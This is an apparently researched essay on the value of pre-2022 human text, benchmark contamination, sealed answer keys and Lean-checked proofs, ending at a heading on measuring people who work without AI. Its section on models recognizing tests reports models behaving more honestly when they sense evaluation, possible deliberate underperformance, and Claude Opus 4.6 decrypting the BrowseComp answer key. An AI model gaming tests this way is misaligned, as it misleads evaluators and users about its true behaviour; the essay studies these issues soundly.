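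## Human-written text from before language models

A linguist with a billion words of old web pages can tolerate a few fakes as long as she knows that people wrote nearly all of the text, whereas a judge needs to know whether a particular deed or video is genuine. Researchers use collections like hers to train language models, study how people use language, build and test programs that detect AI text, and measure how much AI has changed writing. How soon the old text loses its value depends on the use.

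The best-known guide to this text is lowbackgroundsteel.ai, which John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, started in March 2023. The site links to collections such as an August 2022 copy of Wikipedia, the books of Project Gutenberg, and a February 2020 snapshot of open-source code that GitHub stored in a former coal mine in the Arctic. It helps people find these collections but does not preserve them. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, which makes the 2022 copy easier to replace. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about models trained on old Polish text, describes an earlier series of models called TiMaGPT, whose makers reconstructed Wikipedia as it stood in each year from 2011 to 2022. Articles that Wikipedia has since deleted are harder to recover.

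### How old text helps to measure new AI text

A detector misses some AI text and flags some human text by mistake. Suppose it catches a fraction $h$ of AI pages and wrongly flags a fraction $b$ of human ones. If AI wrote a fraction $a$ of all pages, the detector flags $f = ah + (1-a)b$ of them, so

$$a = \frac{f - b}{h - b}.$$

Old text provides $b$, because a detector's flag on a page from 2020 is almost certainly a mistake. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, collected from 2019 to August 2026. They set their main detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1% of the human text in standard test sets. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language.

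The result depends heavily on $b$. Suppose the detector now flags 35% of the mixed pages (an illustrative number) and catches 72% of AI text, as it did on one English test set. Then AI helped write 48% of the pages if $b$ is 1%, but only 15% if $b$ is 28.5%.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI wrote or edited 24% of all pages in August 2026, and 33% of English pages. The overall share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year over the previous two years. Their margin of error is about one point, which is probably too narrow. They used a second detector on English text to compensate for Open Pangram's mistakes, but in their fitted model it did hardly better than chance on web pages, so the result depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

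Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center used the same archive and detector in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, but found signs of AI authorship on a much smaller share of English pages, 10% in July 2026. They didn't correct for the detector's mistakes, but that explains little of the gap. The detector flagged about 1% of their pages from before ChatGPT, and if it catches 72% of AI text, the correction only raises their estimate to 13%. Differences in what each group counted probably explain more of the gap. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with under 500 characters of text. They also seem to have used a looser threshold, since it flagged more old pages, so it would pick up more light editing. AI has probably been used to write or edit between an eighth and a third of English web pages.

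The share is higher among new pages, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages soon after the Internet Archive first saved them, and their detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Bestvater and colleagues also got 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, according to Pew Research Center's methodology. Neither group corrected its figure for detection errors. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing company Graphite, looked only at articles and found that about half of new ones were written mainly by AI, a share that has barely changed since early 2025.

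### Scientific papers and peer reviews

Researchers mostly estimate AI use in scientific writing by counting words. Chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "underscore," so more papers now contain at least one of these marker words. The same formula applies, with $f$ as the fraction of papers that contain a marker and $b$ as the fraction that would contain one if nobody used AI. Kobak and colleagues (2025) reported $f - b$ as a minimum, since dividing it by $h - b$, which can't be more than 1, can't make it smaller. For example, if 10% of abstracts contained a marker before ChatGPT and 40% do now, AI helped with at least 30% of them. If only 70% of AI-assisted abstracts contain a marker ($h = 0.7$), AI helped with 50%.

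Several studies from 2026 build on this method. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applies it to biomedicine, and *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) adapts it to astronomy. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) covers Korean journals, and *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) covers civil engineering.

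| Text | Estimated share with AI assistance | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, end of 2025 | 89% | Assumes that each word's trend from before ChatGPT would have continued in a straight line |
| Astronomy papers, 2025 | 54%, or up to 80% | Depends on how the rate without AI would have changed after 2020 |
| Korean abstracts, 2025 and 2026 | 42% and 72% | Rises to 49% and 81% with a different threshold |
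| Civil engineering abstracts, 2025 | 27% | Misses AI-assisted abstracts that contain no marker words |

"Assistance" from a language model can be minor. Almost all the astronomers who disclosed using one said they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing, but only 0.81% of the 2025 papers contained such a disclosure.

The hardest number to get is $b$. Saad and Ting note that nobody has been able to observe it since November 2022, so every estimate relies on a guess about how people would write today if chatbots didn't exist. They tried three ways of extending the old rate past 2020, and the choice alone moved their 2025 estimate by up to 26 percentage points. Old text is irreplaceable for this use, but even if every copy is intact, it becomes less useful every year because the guess gets worse as 2022 gets further away.

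Marker words are also becoming less common. Use of "delve" fell after it became known in early 2024 as a sign of AI writing. Saad and Ting found that the excess of marker words in astronomy papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026, so someone using a fixed word list could mistake better-hidden AI use for less AI use. To avoid this mistake, they measured the markers in 392 papers whose authors had disclosed AI use.

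Estimates for peer review are rougher. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that Pangram, the company behind the detector, estimated that about 21% of the official reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, were written entirely by AI. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) warns that sorting reviews into human and AI is too simple, because many reviewers probably make the judgments themselves and let AI polish the wording.

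ICML 2026, a similar conference, flagged far fewer reviews. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), it put watermarks in the papers' PDFs to catch reviewers who gave the papers to a chatbot, and this caught about 1% of reviews. The two figures are compatible because ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models, while the reviewers ICML caught had explicitly agreed not to. A watermark also misses anyone who notices and removes it, so 1% is best read as a minimum.

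### Why late 2022 is a convenient cutoff but not a clean one

Most researchers set the cutoff at ChatGPT's release, when AI text began to spread quickly. Visokay and colleagues end their human period in January 2022, when the GPT-3.5 models came into use, and acknowledge that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had already written a few web pages. Pangram's newer commercial detector flagged two of the 20,100 pages they tested from before that date. This suggests very little contamination from models like today's, though the detector might miss GPT-2's clumsier output. People also didn't choose every word of the earlier text, because machine translation and spam templates filled parts of the web long before 2022.

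Wrong dates are a bigger problem for some collections. Saad and Ting date each paper by its first version but read the latest one, so a 2019 paper revised in 2024 can add AI-assisted sentences to the human baseline. A clean collection needs the old version of each file.

### The end of wordfreq

The best-known loss for people who study language is wordfreq, a free database of how often people use words in more than 40 languages. Robyn Speer built it from sources such as Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, books, Twitter and Reddit, and announced in 2024 that she would stop updating it. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’* reports that the last version is still available. Slashdot quotes Speer as doubting that anyone has reliable information about how people have used language since 2021.

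Speer had other reasons besides contamination. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, she writes that people have become defensive about anyone who collects text, because most collectors are now training AI, and that she doesn't want her work mistaken for that. Better detectors of AI text would not have solved either problem.

Her worry about the data was reasonable. In Pew's sample of pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes and a set of words that chatbots favor both became about twice as frequent between 2023 and 2026. A dictionary editor who relied on such pages might wrongly conclude that people had started using "tapestry" more often. But most words are unaffected. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that AI had shifted the frequency of slightly over a thousand words in scientific papers. The study calls this negligible next to the tens of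 millions of unique words in its data, but that comparison understates the effect, because most of those words must be names, typos and rare terms. If the affected words are all among the 14,484 common ones that the study examined, they make up about 7% of that group. Researchers can probably still use text from 2026 to measure how often people write "kidney," but they can't use it to study style.

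### Model collapse

Old text may also matter for training. AI developers take much of their training text from the web, so new models learn partly from older models' output, and errors might build up over generations.

The simplest example replaces the language model with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The first generation fits a curve to $M$ real measurements. The second fits a curve to $M$ numbers drawn at random from the first curve, the third does the same with the second, and so on. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the data most probable. It estimates the variance (a measure of spread) as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample is always at least as close to its own mean as to the true one, so the estimate comes out slightly low on average:

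$$E[\hat\sigma^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)\sigma^2.$$

The loss repeats in each generation, so after $n$ generations the expected variance is $(1 - 1/M)^n$ times the original. With $M = 100$ and $n = 100$, that is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

A typical run loses more variance than the average suggests, because a few lucky runs keep most of theirs and pull the average up. The median run ends with only about 13% of its variance. Dividing by $M - 1$ instead of $M$ removes the bias, but the median run still drops to about 36%, because random gains and losses multiply.

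In a language model, rare words and obscure facts disappear. If a phrase occurs on average once in each generation's training text, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the next batch doesn't contain it. If it is missing, later models can't learn it from that text.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made the problem famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They repeatedly retrained a small language model on the output of its previous version. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When they kept 10% of the original text in every round, the damage was minor.

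That result suggests a way out, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) developed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* Nobody deletes the old web whenever a new model comes out, so they studied what happens if developers keep the real data and add the synthetic data to it. In the bell-curve example, generation $t$ then fits $tM$ numbers, and only the newest $M$ come from the latest curve. That batch is just $1/t$ of the data, so it can't move the fit much, and the expected variance shrinks by a factor of

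$$1 - \frac{1}{Mt^2}$$

instead of $1 - 1/M$. Because $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ adds up to $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, the total loss can never exceed $1.64/M$. With $M = 100$, at least 98% of the variance remains even after infinitely many generations, although real data eventually makes up almost none of the total.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations if synthetic data replaces the real data, but never exceeds 1.64 times its first value if synthetic data is added to the real data. They saw the same pattern in experiments with small language models.

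Other researchers have since argued about which case is realistic. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan et al., 2025) considered developers who keep all their data but can train each model on only a fixed amount of it, so that real text makes up a shrinking share of each model's training data. The models got worse gradually. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) showed that in some regression models, if even 1% of the data is synthetic, adding more data in the same proportion eventually stops helping.

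These results conflict less than they seem to, because a limit on improvement is different from a decline. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the catastrophic predictions rely on conditions that developers don't create, such as throwing away all the real data.

Dolezal and colleagues (2026) think their 35% figure turns collapse from a theoretical risk into an empirical concern. They found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages, the kind of narrowing the theory predicts, but found no significant drop in factual accuracy or variety of style. They also note that text on the web comes from many different models, and nobody knows whether collapse requires a single line of models trained on their own output. They can't answer this with their data, since they measured web pages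 and didn't train any models on them.

A further objection is that developers filter a model's writing before training on it, and a filter can add information that the model lacked. If a program runs each piece of generated code and keeps only what passes the tests, the remaining code will be better than the model's average output. About 40% of the training mixture for Microsoft's phi-4 (2024) was synthetic, and phi-4 beat GPT-4o, which had helped to produce its synthetic data, on difficult science and mathematics questions. Filtering works less well for things nobody can test automatically, such as whether a model still reflects the range of human opinion.

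For training, there is no sharp deadline. Developers need to keep the old crawls, which Common Crawl has published since 2008, but they can decide later how much weight to give them.

### Models that have never read about the future

Old text also allows experiments that nobody can do with an ordinary model. If a chatbot gives a good explanation of why the Second World War was likely, it may simply be repeating what historians wrote afterward. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. They propose using such models to test three abilities:

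- Forecasting. They showed the model descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable it rated each one. Events after 1930 were more surprising to it, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the increase may come from unfamiliar words and not from unexpected events.
- Invention. Researchers could check whether a model can come up with ideas that appeared soon after its cutoff, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.
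- Learning something completely new. Given a few example programs in Python, a language from decades after 1930, the model could sometimes write a correct program of its own. All of these were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Weak results on these tests are hard to interpret because the models are weak in general. A model that failed to discover relativity might lack the physics of 1911, or might just be too small. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. The model answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 56% for the 1930 model and 77% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters.

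A model's success can also mislead, because later text gets into the training data. The 1930 model has learned some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues blame this on modern documents with wrong dates, and on later introductions and footnotes in old books. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, but say they can't remove everything. The makers of GPT-1900, a model trained on text from before 1900, rejected any document with words such as "transistor."

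Turning these models into chatbots causes another leak. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade their model's answers during training, which raised its average score for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. This is a good example of filtered synthetic data improving a model, but the same training left a smaller version answering in listicles, a format people didn't use in 1930. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting their model's example answers to words from a passage published before 1913, plus common words like "the."

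Language models trained on old books give archives a reason to keep their original scans. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Newer AI systems read scans more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts. If a library replaced its scans with such a transcription, nobody could find or remove the insertions.

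Other groups have set more recent cutoffs. Finance researchers train a separate model for each year from about 2000 to 2024, so that a model that seems to predict the stock market can't have been trained on the outcome. This is close to the forecasting test that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested, although the models for 2023 and later will have been trained on some AI writing.

### Can people still collect human text?

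Old text becomes outdated. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites research showing that language models do worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger doesn't fix this. A chatbot trained only on text from before 2022 would have no information about later elections or medicines. Detectors of AI text become outdated too. If people pick up habits from the AI prose they read, a detector trained on human writing from 2021 may start labeling their writing as AI-generated.

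New human text would solve much of this, and people can still produce it. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel*, a blog post by a former technology chief of The New York Times, points out that people are still writing alongside AI, so the problem is telling their work from AI's. Some parts of the web are still mostly human-written. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI wrote or helped write about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov sites, compared with 30% on .com. The .edu and .gov sites are useful sources of formal English, but not of slang.

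Supervising writers gives stronger evidence of human authorship. AITDNA, one of the test sets that Visokay and colleagues used, contains 353 English essays and scientific texts by recruited authors, who wrote 95 of them without AI. The set is large enough to expose a bad detector, but tiny compared with the 1.77 million English pages from before 2022 that the same researchers used to measure false alarms.

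A larger collection would be affordable for some purposes. As an illustration, suppose a national library wants to track words that people use 20 times per million, with an error of about 10%. It needs roughly 100 occurrences of each word, which requires 5 million words of text. If participants write 500 words an hour under supervision and are paid $20 an hour, the collection takes 10,000 hours and costs $200,000, excluding rooms and staff. However, it would consist of essays, so it would miss the private messages and forum arguments in which new words usually spread.

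Even a perfect collection of this kind couldn't provide the number that Saad and Ting are missing, because the volunteers have already lived with chatbots for years. But 2026 is as useful a year as any other for tracking how human language changes from here, and a library that waits until 2030 to start collecting will never have samples from 2026.

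## Tests whose answers are known in advance

An examiner in 2030 can still write a good new test for that year's models. To measure how much models have improved since 2026, however, she also needs the questions that the 2026 models answered, and the newer models may have learned the answers by then.

A test set is a list of questions with an answer key. Because the questions don't change, a higher score should mean a better model rather than an easier test. This holds as long as the models haven't seen the answers, the best models still get some questions wrong, and the key is right.

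Contamination raises scores. If a model has memorized the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and can solve a fraction $a$ of the rest, it scores

$$k + (1-k)a.$$

If a model has memorized 20% of a test's answers and can solve half of the remaining questions, it scores 60%. Researchers can measure how much of a score comes from memory by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for a popular test of school arithmetic in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, but the best models of the time did about as well on both sets.

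A test also stops being useful when the best models get nearly everything right. If one model scores 49 out of 50, a much better model can beat it by only one point, which might be luck. Mistakes in the answer key then start to matter. If 4 of its 50 answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 46, and a model that scores 50 must have given the same four wrong answers.

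### Models that recognize a test

Scores can also mislead if a model behaves differently during a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test example as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Those models are well over a year old, so current ones may do better.

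Whether a model can recognize a test matters most when the test measures behavior. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found evidence that awareness of being tested makes models less likely to withhold or distort information. A model could therefore pass a test of honesty and still deceive real users. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, because a secret question can still look like a test question. Testers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real requests.

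Recognizing a test of ability doesn't make a model more capable, but the model could do badly on purpose. Recognizing the test can also help a model with web access cheat. In March 2026 Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6, while working on a web research test called BrowseComp, guessed that it was being tested, worked out which test it was, and decrypted the answer key using information it found online.

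### Marker strings, held-out tests and sealed answers

The simplest defense is a marker string, a long random code that a test's publisher puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any file that contains it. If a model can later complete the code from its first few characters, some of those files probably got through, because a model is very unlikely to guess 128 random bits. BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests, has such a code. OpenAI still found parts of the collection in GPT-4's training data and left BIG-bench out of the results it published in 2023. A marker also can't catch a question that somebody pastes into a forum without the code.

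A held-out test is meant to keep its questions from models and their developers, but a developer may still have some access. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult math problems, is almost entirely private, but that OpenAI paid for it and has some of the problems and solutions. Even without such an arrangement, a company receives the questions as soon as somebody tests its model over the internet. When Abouzaid and colleagues tried out questions on commercial chatbots, they turned off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

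Some examiners also switch off web search so that a model can't look up the paper behind a question, as *PRL-Bench* (2026) does for physics. This precaution is less effective than it used to be. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 theoretical physics problems, many of which require detailed formulas from the literature. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with web search and 46 without, apparently because it had memorized the formulas.

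Fresh questions are a better defense, provided nobody has published the answers. Many of the physicists who wrote problems for Chandra and colleagues took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed it. One problem moved a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. With web search on, two of the weaker models used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the problem wrong.

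An examiner can combine fresh questions with a commitment to sealed answers:

1. Write the questions and answers, and have another expert check them, without using any AI service that keeps the text.
2. Publish a separate, timestamped commitment to each answer, so that readers can also see how many questions there are.
3. Give the models the questions and collect their answers by a deadline.
4. Reveal the answers, so that anyone can check them against the commitments.

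Sealing the answer key prevents the examiner from changing it after seeing what the models wrote, or from quietly dropping questions that gave embarrassing results, but it doesn't make the key correct.

### What First Proof sealed and what it couldn't

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less but had not published the solutions. They encrypted the answers on February 5 and released them on February 13, which gave anyone about a week to try the questions. Encryption hides the answers as a hash does, but also stores them. The mathematicians had first tried roughly 20 questions on commercial models, partly to check that the models could parse them and wouldn't find an answer the mathematicians had missed.

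One answer had partly leaked anyway, because Martin Hairer had earlier posted a very short sketch of his proof on his homepage. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro quoted the sketch and wrongly described it as containing a detailed proof.

In the organizers' own trials, the best AI answers were right or essentially right on two questions. On one of them, the model improved on the mathematician's solution with a faster method, although she later found the method's main idea in an existing paper. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had probably solved at least five. OpenAI at first believed a sixth proof was correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

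The seal ensured that the mathematicians' answers were fixed in advance, but it could not show how anyone else had produced theirs. OpenAI said that its staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked the model to expand proofs after feedback from experts, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. It also said that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the questions in a week. An outsider who saw only a correct proof could not have known how much of it was human work.

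The organizers therefore ran the tests themselves for the second round, in June. Each of four AI systems got ten new problems and 24 hours, with no human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Thirty mathematicians graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least one system solved 7 of the 10 problems, apart from small errors or missing citations.

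Before the test, the people who set the problems also had to write down how hard they thought each one was and what a solution would need. Richard Schwartz had adapted a problem from his own published proof about paper Möbius bands. He predicted that an AI would have to either invent its own proof or translate his into a different setting. Three systems solved it, all by translating his proof. Some reused his labels for points, and two didn't cite his paper. This falls between contamination and original work, because the training data didn't contain the answer but did contain something close to it. Only a person who knew the paper could judge how similar the two were.

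By October, tests in this format were nearly too easy for the systems. First Proof (2026) reported that the best system in its third round, ProofCouncil, had solved 9 of 10 new problems, and that each problem was solved by at least one system. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 7 on its own for $36.

The organizers say that both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model solved two more problems than in June. But these were different problems. The limit on the length of the human proofs had risen from 8 pages to 12, and a new scoring rule penalized wrong answers. With only ten questions, luck alone can easily produce a gap of two. If OpenAI's June model had a 50% chance on each problem and Astra a 70% chance, the standard error of the difference would be

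$$\sqrt{10 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 2.1 \text{ problems}.$$

The models surely did improve between June and October, but these scores are weak evidence of how much.

### When the model corrects the key

TheoPhysEval is an example of a model becoming more reliable than the people who wrote the answer key. Each problem would take a world expert about a day or less and has a numerical answer that is hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right with web search, at an average cost of $2.33.

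Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they looked closer and consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. After the physicists corrected the solutions, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

Even the one remaining failure may be partly due to the question's wording. The question asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no model solved it. Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt." Two other questions left some conventions open, so the final answer key accepts each of the choices the models made.

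A simple calculation shows why the corrections came so late in the history of AI testing. Suppose experts get 5% of their solutions wrong, and a model gets 40% of the problems wrong, independently of the experts. When the two disagree, the model is right only about 7% of the time, so the examiner can safely trust the key. If the model gets just 2% wrong, it is right in

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.05}{0.98 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05} \approx 71\%$$

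of the disagreements. (The last term covers cases where both are wrong in different ways.) At that point a disagreement mostly tells the examiner to recheck the key.

Rechecking only the disagreements, however, can raise the model's score but never lower it, because nobody looks at questions where the model and the key made the same mistake. The calculation assumes that such shared mistakes are rare, but some of the physicists used AI to help solve their own problems, so the same AI error could appear in both the key and the model's answer. An examiner could guard against this by rechecking a random sample of the agreements and having someone redo each disputed calculation without seeing the model's answer. She should also publish the original key alongside the corrected one, with a reason for every change.

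The corrected answer key still rests on human judgment as long as physicists can follow the calculation and see where they went wrong. They could do that here because each problem had taken an expert about a day. If a solution took people a year to check, they would have to either keep a key that is probably wrong or accept the model's answer on trust. A test scored against that answer would only measure how well other models agree with the one that produced it.

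### Checking proofs without a key

Tests in mathematics can use problems nobody has solved, because Lean can check a proof without a known answer. People still have to write each problem's statement in Lean's formal language. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a model has to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four AIs tested solved none.

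The program can itself have bugs. Developers found one in Lean's core this year that could have let it accept a false proof. Running the proof through a second checker, written by different people, makes it much less likely that such a bug will let a false proof through. Checking can also take a lot of computing power and memory. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The writer's computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

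The larger risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it does. Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would never accept a proof of this version, so someone who only wanted a proof would soon notice the error. But in a test where models may prove or disprove each statement, a model could get full marks for "disproving" Fermat's Last Theorem by setting $a$, $b$ and $c$ to 0.

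A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it has a valid proof. If somebody limited $n$ to exactly 3 by mistake, the statement would cover only cubes, a case that Euler had largely settled in the 18th century. If the conditions contradicted each other, say by requiring $n$ to be both above and below 3, no numbers would meet them and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. In either case the headline would be wrong even though the program had worked correctly.

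Mistakes like these are easy to spot in two lines of code, but modern theorems often depend on definitions that nobody had formalized before. According to Xena, a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal statement means. The writer has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest definitions, and says the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

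A proof of a known theorem is reasonable evidence that the definitions it uses are correct, because an error in a definition would often make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But it is weak evidence against errors that make the theorem easier to prove. For example, the theorem that every simple group is on a certain list becomes easier to prove if a faulty definition makes the list too long.

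People can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. In October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might well have assumed it did. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena wrote that nobody had yet done this systematically, though the writer expected the papers to pass.

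### What five experts had to judge about Yang–Mills

On October 26, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof is 1,147 pages long (Lausson 2026, *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*). OpenAI gave it to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross.

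Lean could search the 1,147 pages for a faulty step, so the committee didn't have to. According to Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee was comparing the definitions and the statement of the theorem with the standard ones in physics and mathematics in early November, and the formal proof with the written one. In a later statement with the same title, Douglas and colleagues explain that the hard question for a problem like this is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced."

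The formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem of the form "there is a theory with properties A, B and C" doesn't establish this if another theory also has those properties. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The experts also found that the proof didn't properly credit the earlier work it relies on, a problem Lean can't detect.

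The proof was correct, but the original formal statement wasn't enough to show it. People fixed the problem within about a month, though they could hardly have checked such a long proof by hand in that time.

The review worked because physicists already agreed on which conditions a Yang–Mills theory has to satisfy. If an AI invents a new theory along with its own definitions, reviewers have no accepted standard to compare it with. Mathematicians could still ask what the new theory implies about older objects, such as whole numbers, and have Lean check those results, but even this is often impossible outside mathematics.

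### New questions or one fixed scale?

If tests expire so quickly, perhaps people should stop trying to preserve them. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics test, argues for continually adding new questions, because models improve until a fixed set no longer distinguishes them, and because public questions and solutions get into training data. First Proof has moved toward this too, with a fourth round planned for January 2027.

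New questions are clearly better for a company choosing a model this month, but much worse for a government that wants to know whether AI progress has sped up since 2026, as the comparison between First Proof's rounds shows. Adamczewski and Bloom kept their 68 problems fixed for this reason, and gave every model the same budget of $300 per problem. But once somebody publishes a solution to one of the problems, later models can learn it, and the set of usable problems shrinks. The test also can't distinguish between the four AIs that scored zero.

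An examiner can get most of the benefits of both by writing many questions at once and dividing them at random into sealed sets. Suppose she writes 500 questions in 2026, publishes their hashes, and opens a set of 50 each year. The sets are equally hard on average because chance decided which question went where, and nobody can train on a set before she opens it. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is

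$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

for each set, or about 10 points for the difference between two years. She could detect a rise from 50% to 80%, but not reliably one from 50% to 60%.

The plan has two weaknesses. Other researchers may publish some of the answers before she opens the sets. Models may also get everything right by 2029, and the remaining sets could then only show whether cheaper models have caught up. She should therefore include questions that are far too hard for today's models, but she also needs to know their answers. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable questions a year, even of the kind that models now mostly solve. At three each, it would take about 170 mathematicians a year to produce 500 questions.

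Keeping old models is a cheaper way to compare the difficulty of two tests. If OpenAI's June model had also taken the October test, the organizers could have seen whether the new problems were harder. An old model can be used to compare any two tests this way, as long as it gets a reasonable share of the questions on each right. Companies eventually retire their models, but anyone can store a model whose weights are public and run it again years later.

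The tests most worth sealing are difficult questions outside pure mathematics whose answers experts have worked out and checked without AI. Sealing adds little for questions that today's best models already answer, or for problems that Lean can check. People can write new questions in 2030, but by then it may be hard to find an expert who would solve them without asking a model, and harder still to prove that no model was used. Once an answer key exists, sealing and timestamping it takes almost no effort, and would give later researchers a set of answers, including the experts' mistakes, that no model had influenced.

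## Measuring people who work without AI

Programmers who will work without AI are already hard to recruit, which makes it hard to measure how much AI helps them. If a company's programmers finish 20% more tasks after it buys an AI tool, the tool may be responsible, or the company may have hired better people or picked easier tasks. A randomized trial removes this doubt by letting chance decide which tasks people do with AI. The effect on working time is

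$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1,$$

so a value of −0.2 means that AI saves 20% of the time. The bottom of the fraction is a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of people on a task.

People can make this baseline unreliable by refusing to work without AI, using it secretly, or losing the ability to work without it. Refusals tend to make AI look less useful than it is, because the people who gain most from it are the most likely to refuse. Secret use has the same effect. Loss of skill makes AI look more useful, because people using AI are then compared with people who have gotten worse at working without it.

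### How METR lost its comparison group

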